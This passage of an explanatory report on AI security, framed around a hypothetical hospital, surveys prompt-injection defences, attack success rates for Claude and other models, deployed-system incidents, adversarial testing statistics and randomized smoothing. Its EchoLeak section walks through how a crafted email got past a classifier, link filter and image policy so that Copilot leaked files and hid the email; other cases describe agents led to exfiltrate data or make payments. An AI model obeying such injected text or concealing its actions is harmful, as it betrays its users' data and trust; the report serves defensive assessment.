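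*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, however, calls the drawback comparatively modest on the basis of the AgentDojo tests, and predicts that it will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code. That is plausible, because the first model has to plan the whole task before any documents have been read. Tasks in which the next step depends on a document's contents will remain awkward for any design of this type.

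Some restrictions interfere less with an agent's tasks. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for each request, lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests and held the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini to 7.7%. But *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that run commands on a computer, found that an adapted version of Progent cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models. A simplified control based on CaMeL reduced task completion less in those tests but left attack success roughly unchanged. It kept CaMeL's central idea of fixing permissions from the user's request alone but omitted the interpreter and the isolated model, so the result does not test the full design.

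Of the defences that *INFUSE* added in this comparison, only Meta SecAlign measurably improved security. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat the same approach 96% of the time. The two results are compatible because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence, while *INFUSE* used a fixed set. A buyer can therefore learn little from a defence's name. A hospital would need results for its own combination of model, defence and tasks, against an attacker who knows about all three.

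CaMeL also protects actions better than content. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent does what the attacker wanted, for example by making a payment. Like other limits on a model's privileges, CaMeL would not necessarily stop a malicious letter from making the hospital's model leave a finding out of a draft.

### One attempt and a hundred

Most of the success rates above describe single attempts, and attackers can usually try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the formula for false traffic signs also gives the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts:

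1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker has a better than even chance after 69 attempts. A defence that stops 99% of attacks is weaker than it sounds, because sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

The table below compares the formula with published tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The test figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column shows the formula's results.

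| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Repetition helped the attacker every time, though less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt in half of all situations and no chance in the rest. The average chance is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of situations, rather than the 63% the formula predicts, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

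Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has better odds at the next attempt, which is how the adaptive attacks on the 12 defences worked.

If many hospitals use the same model, their risks are linked. Suppose an attacker sends the same letter to 100 hospitals, with a 1% chance of succeeding at each. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one hospital was affected would be 63%. If all 100 models reacted identically, the chance would be only 1%, but then all 100 would be affected on the same day. The expected number of affected hospitals is one in both cases, but a regulator would probably worry more about the second.

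The meaning of a published rate also depends on what it counts. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut attack success against Opus 4.5 in its browser extension from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the 1.4% is the share of all attacks that worked, not the share of environments in which at least one did. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The real chance is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in the weaker environments, but it is unlikely to be as low as 1.4%.

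### Whether current models have changed the picture

The best models of late 2026 resist prompt injection far better than those in most of the experiments above. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, 33.6% of attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts. Against Opus 5, released in July 2026, 2.0% succeeded within 15. The two tests may not have used the same attacks, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios described in Opus 5's system card, the test report a developer publishes with a new model.

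Some of the progress comes from safeguards outside the model. According to VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.8 system card, attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A vendor that builds a medical product on the same model should not assume that the lower rate applies, because its product may lack the protections in Anthropic's own software.

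Developers ran or commissioned many of these tests. Gray Swan has since published a comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch reporting, states that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest failure rates for prompt injection, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot.

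The gap matters in medicine because Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hospitals have good reason to prefer such models, since patient records can then stay on site. In the tracker, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A hospital that chose one for privacy could end up with much weaker protection against injection, and would have to build or buy additional safeguards.

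Low rates may also reflect the limits of the tests as much as the robustness of the models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's latest models scored so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests were no longer very informative. OpenAI responded by training a model to invent new attacks. In Gray Swan's test, reported the same month, attackers still beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. PromptArmor, which works on AI security, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks on realistic business tasks succeed against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so it should be confirmed independently, but it is consistent with the history of defences that looked strong until someone designed a new attack.

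A model's vulnerability can also depend on how it is used. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time through a graphical interface. Even with safeguards, attacks through that interface succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. None of the figures for current models comes from a system that drafts radiology reports, so the hospital's vendor would have to measure that risk with its own letters, images and safeguards.

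## Incidents and practitioners' reports from deployed systems

Experiments show that attacks on AI can work, but only records from real use can show whether people carry them out and who gets hurt. These records are easy to misread because "incident" can mean three things: a flaw that researchers find in a product already in use and report to the vendor, an attack on a product by a malicious party, or an attack that does confirmed harm, such as theft or a wrong diagnosis. Most of the well-documented AI-specific cases are flaws that researchers found.

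### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak those files by sending the employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack. The attacker needed no access to Copilot, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. It was enough that the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. The attack then had four steps:

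1. Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for injected instructions. Aim's researchers worded the email like a normal request to a colleague, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. A filter was supposed to remove such links but didn't recognise the format.
3. The address was that of an image, which the employee's software tried to load automatically. The request for the image carried the information with it.
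4. A security policy blocked images from unknown sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft service that the policy trusted.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed a broken image at most.

Only the first two steps of the attack depend on a language model. The faulty link filter, the automatic loading and the overly trusted service are weaknesses familiar to web security specialists, and fixing one of them could have stopped the leak. A quality team would have had to test both the model and the software around it to find the whole attack.

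Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported the flaw, and announced it on June 11. Customers didn't have to do anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft runs the service, so it is well placed to know, but outsiders can't check the claim.

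Only researchers demonstrating EchoLeak are known to have carried it out, so Reddy and Gujral exaggerate in calling it the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to actually steal data from a production system. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the technique as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports an earlier flaw in the same assistant, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Unlike EchoLeak, the earlier attack required the victim to click on a link.

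Researchers have since found similar flaws in other assistants. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a calendar invitation that made Google's Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new event. In many companies, the attacker could read that event. Google fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Attacks on ChatGPT show that a single fix may achieve little. In 2025 the security firm Radware found that one email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak the contents of a Gmail inbox. The attack sent out the data by having ChatGPT alter web addresses, and OpenAI blocked such alterations in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Radware then got around this fix by using addresses prepared in advance. Radware reported the new flaw in September,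 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. Each fix blocked one way of sending out data, but the model could still treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

### Malicious instructions on the open web

Scans of public websites show that people other than researchers are attempting indirect prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two scans. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, and the security firm Forcepoint looked for suspicious phrases on live sites. Some of the hidden instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI to write like a bird. Others were meant to manipulate search results, obtain passwords for software services or make an agent delete its user's files.

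Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Without the starting number, the increase could be dozens of pages or many thousands. Google also left social media out of the scan and had to deal with a very large number of false positives, because many pages that contain an injection are articles explaining injections.

Forcepoint published ten examples of prompt injection payloads found in the wild. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one gave an agent complete instructions for paying $5,000 through PayPal. The detail leaves little doubt about the author's intent, but it isn't evidence that any agent made the payment. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers thought the attempts to delete files were unlikely to work and saw no particularly sophisticated attacks.

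The number of pages with injections is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found confirmed injections on thousands of pages, but most came from a fairly small set of templates. One person with a template can put injections on hundreds of sites, but reusable templates also make it easy for new attackers to start.

Reports from later in 2026 suggest growing criminal interest in indirect prompt injection. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

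The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and for data from the computers they ran on. The company described this as a measure against abuse of its services and said it would stop. Whether this was malicious is debatable, but it was a deliberate injection by an identified organisation, which the web scans can rarely establish.

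None of these cases is a confirmed attack on a medical device, a vehicle or an industrial control system. The web pages targeted any agent that read them, so a hospital agent that browses the web could still encounter one. The 2026 network intrusions by AI agents are a different problem because the AI was the attacker.

### What the public lists record

People often use three public lists to judge how common attacks on AI systems are. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of attack techniques, with case studies of both criminal attacks and researchers' demonstrations. The AI Incident Database collects reports, many of them from the press, of harm or near-harm involving AI, including accidents. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

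EchoLeak has the number CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has a copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which contains a one-sentence description, the affected product, the type of flaw, a severity score and the dates. The record lists the type as "command injection", which also covers flaws in software without AI. Anyone who counted AI flaws by type would therefore either miss EchoLeak or include many unrelated bugs.

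Organizations can disagree about how severe a flaw is. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores estimate potential rather than actual damage.

The number of entries in any of these lists therefore doesn't measure the number of attacks. EchoLeak has a CVE entry but no known victim. A criminal who plants instructions on a thousand web pages may add no entries, because the pages aren't a flaw in any one product. A list can also grow because researchers search harder or vendors disclose more.

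### Eight "real-world" cases

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined how real the published "real-world" attacks were. They took cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS and added some well-known papers. To count as real, an attack had to happen outside academic research, against the will of the organisation affected, and with intent to do harm. The table gives their main reservations about the eight cases and the remedies they suggested.

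| Case | Reservation | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to malware to get it past Cylance's antivirus program | Outsiders found the flaw and disclosed it | A more robust model |
| Copying a translation service by querying it | Academic work, with only one pair of languages | None needed |
| A face-recognition company's code and training data left open online | Outsiders found the leak and disclosed it | Store original data offline, mark the working copy and limit what queries reveal |
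| A printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academic work, and the patch draws attention to the wearer | Crop out the patch or have a person check |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Outsiders found the flaw, and other parts of the system still worked | None needed |
| Deepfakes used to pass face recognition at a Chinese tax office | Ordinary security measures could have prevented it | Fingerprints or registration in person |
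| Google's claim that Bing copied its search results | None | None needed |
| A sound that fools voice identification | Academic work, and it needs a room of known size | Accept only registered devices |

Six of the eight cases were academic experiments or problems that outsiders found and disclosed. In the seventh, Google accused Bing of copying its results, but Microsoft denied doing so in the way Google described. The eighth, the attack on the tax office, was the only clear crime, and it did serious harm. The attackers stole people's photographs, animated them to pass the identity check and used the stolen identities to submit invoices, which brought them $77 million.

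Raff and colleagues concluded that conventional measures would have greatly reduced the risk in most cases. They thought robust models were most useful when a break-in has exposed the model or its data, or when customers receive a copy of the model that they can take apart, as with Cylance's antivirus program.

The study is useful mainly for showing how few of these cases had a malicious attacker. Its judgement of the remedies is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't test them, and it is easy to name a measure that would have stopped an attack once its details are known. The researchers also excluded attacks that people carried out without the help of algorithms. The best known of these is the attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and began posting racist messages after Twitter users taught it to. A count of malicious attacks on AI should include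 Tay, because it was a plain case of data poisoning by hostile outsiders.

The study also rates poisoning as unrealistic, calling it difficult and often ineffective. That view was reasonable in 2023 but is less convincing now that Souly and colleagues have found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with model size.

### When a robust model is worth its price

Raff and colleagues support their advice with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model treats attacks like any other input. The two error rates are then:

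- ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*
- robust model: 1 − *A* + *z*

If all errors are equally serious and robust training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when *z* = *A* × *p*, where *z* is the robust model's accuracy, *A* is the standard model's accuracy and *p* is the share of inputs that are not attacks. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. In the Gmail experiments, one version of adversarial training lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, so it would be worth using only if at least about 2% of all files were attacks.

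An error caused by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one, because the attacker can choose the victim and the moment. Suppose somebody alters one in 10,000 X-rays at the imaginary hospital, and a robust classifier would be 93% accurate instead of 95%. The robust classifier would be worth having only if an error caused by an attack did at least 215 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That ratio would be hard to reach in medicine, where a missed collapsed lung is equally dangerous to the patient whatever the cause.

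The calculation depends on *p*, which nobody knows for a hospital. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts recheck a random sample of the model's decisions, which puts an upper limit on *p*. If experts checked 3,000 random X-rays and found no tampering, the hospital could be 95% confident that the share of altered images was below 0.1%. At 100,000 X-rays a year, that could still mean almost 100 altered images. The method also fails if the experts can't recognise an altered image.

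The share of attacks may also change. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their other defences, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option, and they advise companies to plan for robustness in the long term.

They write that health institutions "do not yet seem to suffer" from adversarial attacks on AI. They explain that criminals earn more from ransomware, and that someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis can change the patient's record more easily than alter a scan undetected. They see a greater danger for governments, banks and companies whose models many customers use. Those companies would include the vendor of the hospital's classifier, even if the hospital alone is an unattractive target.

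### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In the strongest attacks on image classifiers, the attacker uses gradients to choose how to alter the image. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do this too. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

A cybersecurity company then gave the team data from a detector of phishing sites, which are fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector had been uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to review by hand. Most of the pages simply looked unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small number of the others, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 pages that evaded the detector with tricks that had been known for decades.

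This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent, because the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-made adversarial example might have led the detector to confidently classify a page as harmless, and nobody would have reviewed it. The researchers acknowledge this gap and answer the question posed in their presentation with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

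In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, a few hundred extra queries may matter less than days of extra work, yet researchers mostly measure the effort of an attack in queries. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human labour.

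Nasr and colleagues, who tested Gmail's file classifier, replied that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best ones. They said this would otherwise work much like their own attack. If so, the absence of gradients is less reassuring than it seems. Yet in 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy still cited the lack of concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to get past intrusion detection.

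Because of prompt injection, it is no longer safe to assume that attackers ignore AI. Prompt injection requires no gradients, and attackers have more to gain now that agents can read private files and make payments. But the web scans still fit the view that attackers choose the easiest method that works, since most of the injections in them are crude and copied from templates. Evtimov and colleagues warned in 2020 that crude attacks were just as hard to defend against as adversarial examples.

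### What practitioners report

People who build and run AI systems may know of attacks that never reach a public list, but the older surveys suggest that few of them were looking for attacks. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models, and later interviews in which most practitioners knew little about attacks on machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues report that several industry participants at a 2022 research seminar remarked that "real attackers guess". The surveys don't show whether the companies were complacent or correctly judged that other threats were more urgent.

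McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for an hour each. They asked about data quality, the European Union's principles for trustworthy AI, and compliance with standards and regulations. The interviewees' concerns included security vulnerabilities, but the interviews weren't designed to measure how often their systems had been attacked.

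The answers are more informative about assurance. Thirteen of the 15 respondents described a rush to introduce AI without proper attention to risk. Eleven mentioned a lack of AI-specific standards, and eight a lack of tools for assessing AI. Two spoke of financial pressure on auditors to approve what they inspect. Ten said they had to trust blindly that outside suppliers complied with the rules. Their reliance on suppliers is another reason for caution about the World Economic Forum's finding that most organisations now assess the security of AI tools, since an assessment based on a supplier's word may miss a great deal.

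The fifteen people were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they can't represent an industry. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, but none was a machine-learning engineer. Seven worked for companies that provide software online, and none was listed under medicine, transport or energy. Their complaints about standards concerned trustworthy AI in general, including bias and explainability, so they can't be read as a request for separate security certificates.

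### Attacks that leave no record

Calculating the rate of attack requires both the number of attacks and the number of systems exposed to them. The public lists don't include a count of all the hospitals, cars and power stations that use AI, so even a complete list of attacks would not give the risk to any one of them.

The list of attacks is far from complete, because a good attack can be hard to notice. In the Radware demonstrations, the data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer would have found no trace of the attack in its own network records.

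*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, describes how the security firm Dragos tried to detect hidden leaks by sending about two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. As traps, each prompt contained unique web addresses and login details that nobody else had any reason to use. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the login details. Dragos blames compromised providers, middlemen who read customers' prompts without permission, and careless handling of data. None of this requires fooling a model, so these may not be AI-specific attacks, but customers without such traps would probably never have known about the leaks.

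Organisations that notice an attack may keep quiet to protect their reputation or avoid lawsuits. Security firms have an incentive to publicise what they find, since a striking discovery with a memorable name such as EchoLeak or ZombieAgent is good advertising. Public reports therefore cover new types of attack more than repeats of old ones, even though the repeats may do more harm.

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Suppose attackers alter images at 20 hospitals every year. In the first year, two hospitals notice and one reports it publicly. In the second, better monitoring allows ten to notice, and five report it publicly. The number of publicly reported attacks would rise fivefold even though the actual number had not changed.

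A hospital could adapt the method Dragos used by planting fictitious patients in its database, with contact details that nobody should use. An email to one of those addresses would reveal that records had leaked. Detecting changes to a real patient's scan would require a different check, such as comparing the image the classifier received with the original on the scanner.

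## What adversarial testing, certified robustness and assurance cases can show

The imaginary hospital can't learn from records of past incidents how well its own X-ray system would withstand an attack, so somebody has to gather that evidence in advance. Testers can attack the system, a mathematical proof can rule out certain attacks, and the hospital can check where the model came from and monitor it in use. None of these methods covers every attack. An assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, is a way to work out what the methods establish together.

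### An adversarial test from start to finish

Testers begin by writing down the threat model. For the hospital's classifier, they might assume an insider who can alter images on their way from the scanner, sees only the order of the radiologists' list, and can try 50 versions of an image before anyone notices. The insider wants the classifier to label an X-ray of a collapsed lung "normal". To test for attacks by a dishonest vendor, they would need a different threat model and test.

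The testers then decide what result would be acceptable before running the test, because a vendor that chooses its target afterwards can declare almost any result good enough. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the AI assessment catalogue of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, requires developers to set and justify a target range for each kind of disturbance. They must also define an "application boundary", the level of disturbance up to which the model must work correctly.

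Published attacks are a sensible starting point because they take few resources to run and make results comparable. Testers should add attacks designed for the type of image, since Dietrich and McShannon's ultrasound attacks did far more damage than a general-purpose attack with the same number of queries. They should also try crude methods, such as substituting another patient's X-ray. Poretschkin and colleagues warn against test data that resemble the training data too closely. A model whose training included images rotated by 90 degrees may pass a test with the same rotations but fail at 45 degrees. A classifier can likewise do well against the one attack used in its adversarial training but badly against others.

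Next, the testers adapt their attacks to the defence. If the system blurs each image before classifying it, they look for changes that survive blurring. If it raises an alarm after ten suspicious images in a day, they submit nine. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined looked strong until someone adapted the attacks to them.

The testers also have to check that their attack works. An attack that is allowed to change an image without limit should succeed every time. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and a low success rate is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

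The score in an adversarial test depends on what the testers count. Suppose the test set contains 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the classifier finds 190 of them without an attack. With 50 attempts per image, the attack makes it miss 38 of those 190. The attack success rate is 38 out of 190, or 20%, and the adversarial accuracy is 152 out of 200, or 76%. If the testers instead divided the 38 successes by the thousands of attempts, they would report a success rate of about 0.5%. They should also record how many of the 38 patients a radiologist would have seen too late, since that is the harm the hospital wants to prevent.

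The vendor then repairs what it can, perhaps by retraining the classifier, restricting access to the images or adding a rule that catches the error later. In the retest, the testers repeat the attacks that worked and design new ones for the repaired system. They also measure ordinary accuracy again, because a repair can reduce it, as adversarial training did for Gmail's file classifier. Keeping some attacks secret from the developers helps prevent them from fixing only the examples they have seen.

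### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts in the retest and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 attempts, the limit is about 1%. A single success would have raised it to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the testers would need 30,000 attempts without a success.

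The rule requires independent attempts. If the testers made 30 slightly different versions of each of ten X-rays, and the attacks on all versions of an X-ray succeed or fail together, they have ten independent attempts rather than 300, and the upper limit is about 26%. Testers who want to report a low limit therefore need many different patients, scanners and attacks.

The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the testers chose 300 attacks at random from a published collection, the limit applies to that collection. A real attacker doesn't choose at random and may invent an attack that isn't in any collection. For the PIGuard filter in the *AutoDojo* experiments, for example, a 1% limit calculated from the standard injections would have been correct for those injections but far too low for the improved ones.

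A tester with a limited budget will often learn more from trying a new type of attack than from repeating an old one another thousand times.

### A guarantee from random noise

Certified robustness does not depend on testers thinking of the right attacks, but it covers only a precisely defined set of changes to the input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes randomized smoothing as the state of the art, because it works on large networks of any design. Most methods that analyse a network's internal calculations can handle only models much smaller than those used in practice.

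For one X-ray, randomized smoothing works as follows:

1. A program makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.
2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the system's answer.
3. The program uses the votes to calculate a cautious lower limit for *p*, the probability that the classifier gives this label to a noisy copy.
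4. If *p* is above one half, no change to the original image smaller than *R* can alter the answer, where *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A probability of 0.9 gives about 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.5, *R* is about 0.64. *R* is a straight-line distance, as in the theorem on adversarial examples.

The guarantee is possible because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. An attacker who moves the image a distance *d* can't reduce the winning label's share of the votes below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. With *p* = 0.9 and *σ* = 0.5, a change of 0.3 leaves the winning label with at least 75% of the votes. The guarantee ends at a distance of 0.64, where the lower limit reaches 50%.

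Since nobody can try every possible noise pattern, the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. With *σ* = 0.5, if 9,000 of the copies got the same label, the cautious estimate of *p* would be slightly below 0.9 and *R* would be about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 got the same label, *R* could not exceed about 1.6.

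These distances are small for an image with 150,528 values. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.42 of a grey level, too little to register in an ordinary digital image. Changing every value by one grey level, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier, gives a distance of 1.52, which is outside the guarantee. Turning a single pixel from black to white is also outside it, because changing three values by 1 each gives a distance of 1.73.

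More noise allows a larger *R* but makes the image harder to read. With *σ* = 0.5, the typical noise in each value is half the full range from black to white, which would probably hide some faint signs of disease on an X-ray. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) observes that classifiers tend to perform poorly under smoothing because they don't cope well with noise, so developers train them on noisy images. Another approach is to put a denoiser, a model that removes noise, in front of the classifier.

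### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce this trade-off by using a second model to set the amount of noise for each image. Their proof still holds if that amount stays constant around the image, and they used smoothing to certify that too. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that holds up to the stated distance.

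| Noise | Distance 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, *σ* = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, *σ* = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen for each image, classifier retrained | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The new method beat an earlier method with adjustable noise by 8.6% to 17.1% at distances from 0.5 to 1.5. But fixed noise of 0.5 did slightly better than the new method at every distance up to 1.5, and fixed noise of 1.0 did better at 2.0. The new method's advantage is that one system offers some guarantee at all these distances without losing much accuracy. Even the best result at a distance of 1.0 left almost half the photographs without a correct and guaranteed answer.

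Computing time is a smaller obstacle for the hospital. Using one graphics card on a public set of small images, Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds for their own method. A hospital with 100,000 images of that size a year could process them with ordinary smoothing in about 16 days of continuous work. X-rays are much larger, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* mentions tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies as typical, so processing would take longer. The hospital would also have to use the noisy vote in daily operation, because the guarantee doesn't apply to the original classifier.

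*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to network traffic. In a test with attacks prepared on a substitute model, the system's rate of resistance exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on one data set. This is consistent with certified accuracy being a lower limit, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the test included only samples that the system had classified correctly before the attack. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might have come closer to the limit.

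### Attacks outside the guarantee

The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than *R*, such as rotating or shifting an image or putting a sticker on an object. It also doesn't stop someone from copying the model. It may protect against a backdoor trigger smaller than *R*, but not against a white square in the corner of an X-ray. Randomized smoothing was designed for classification, so it doesn't transfer directly to the model that drafts reports. Distance between pixel values also has no obvious equivalent for a malicious sentence in a referral letter.

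Researchers call *R* and the guarantee together a certificate, although no certification body is involved. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that a certificate doesn't show that the classifier's answer is right. It measures how far the image is from one that would get a different answer. If an attacker altered the X-ray before it reached the classifier, the system could issue a certificate for the wrong answer. A classifier that labelled every X-ray "normal" would get the largest possible certificate each time.

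Certified accuracy avoids this problem in a test because the testers know the correct labels, but the hospital doesn't know the correct label for a new patient. Cullen and colleagues therefore think users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. They also advise against showing certificates to outsiders, because an attacker can use them to narrow the search for an adversarial example.

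They accept that any improvement in robustness is still an improvement, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other security measures. The danger depends partly on how a vendor describes the result. A hospital may relax its other controls if it reads "certified against attack", but is less likely to if it reads that the system's answer can't change when someone alters the image by less than half a grey level per value.

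### Checks on data and suppliers

Neither adversarial tests nor smoothing can show that the training data were clean. Data provenance is a record of where each item came from, who changed it and when. Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to record who may see or change data, how often, for what reason and under what conditions. If a clinic later turns out to have supplied false labels, the vendor can use these records to find the clinic's images, remove them and retrain the model.

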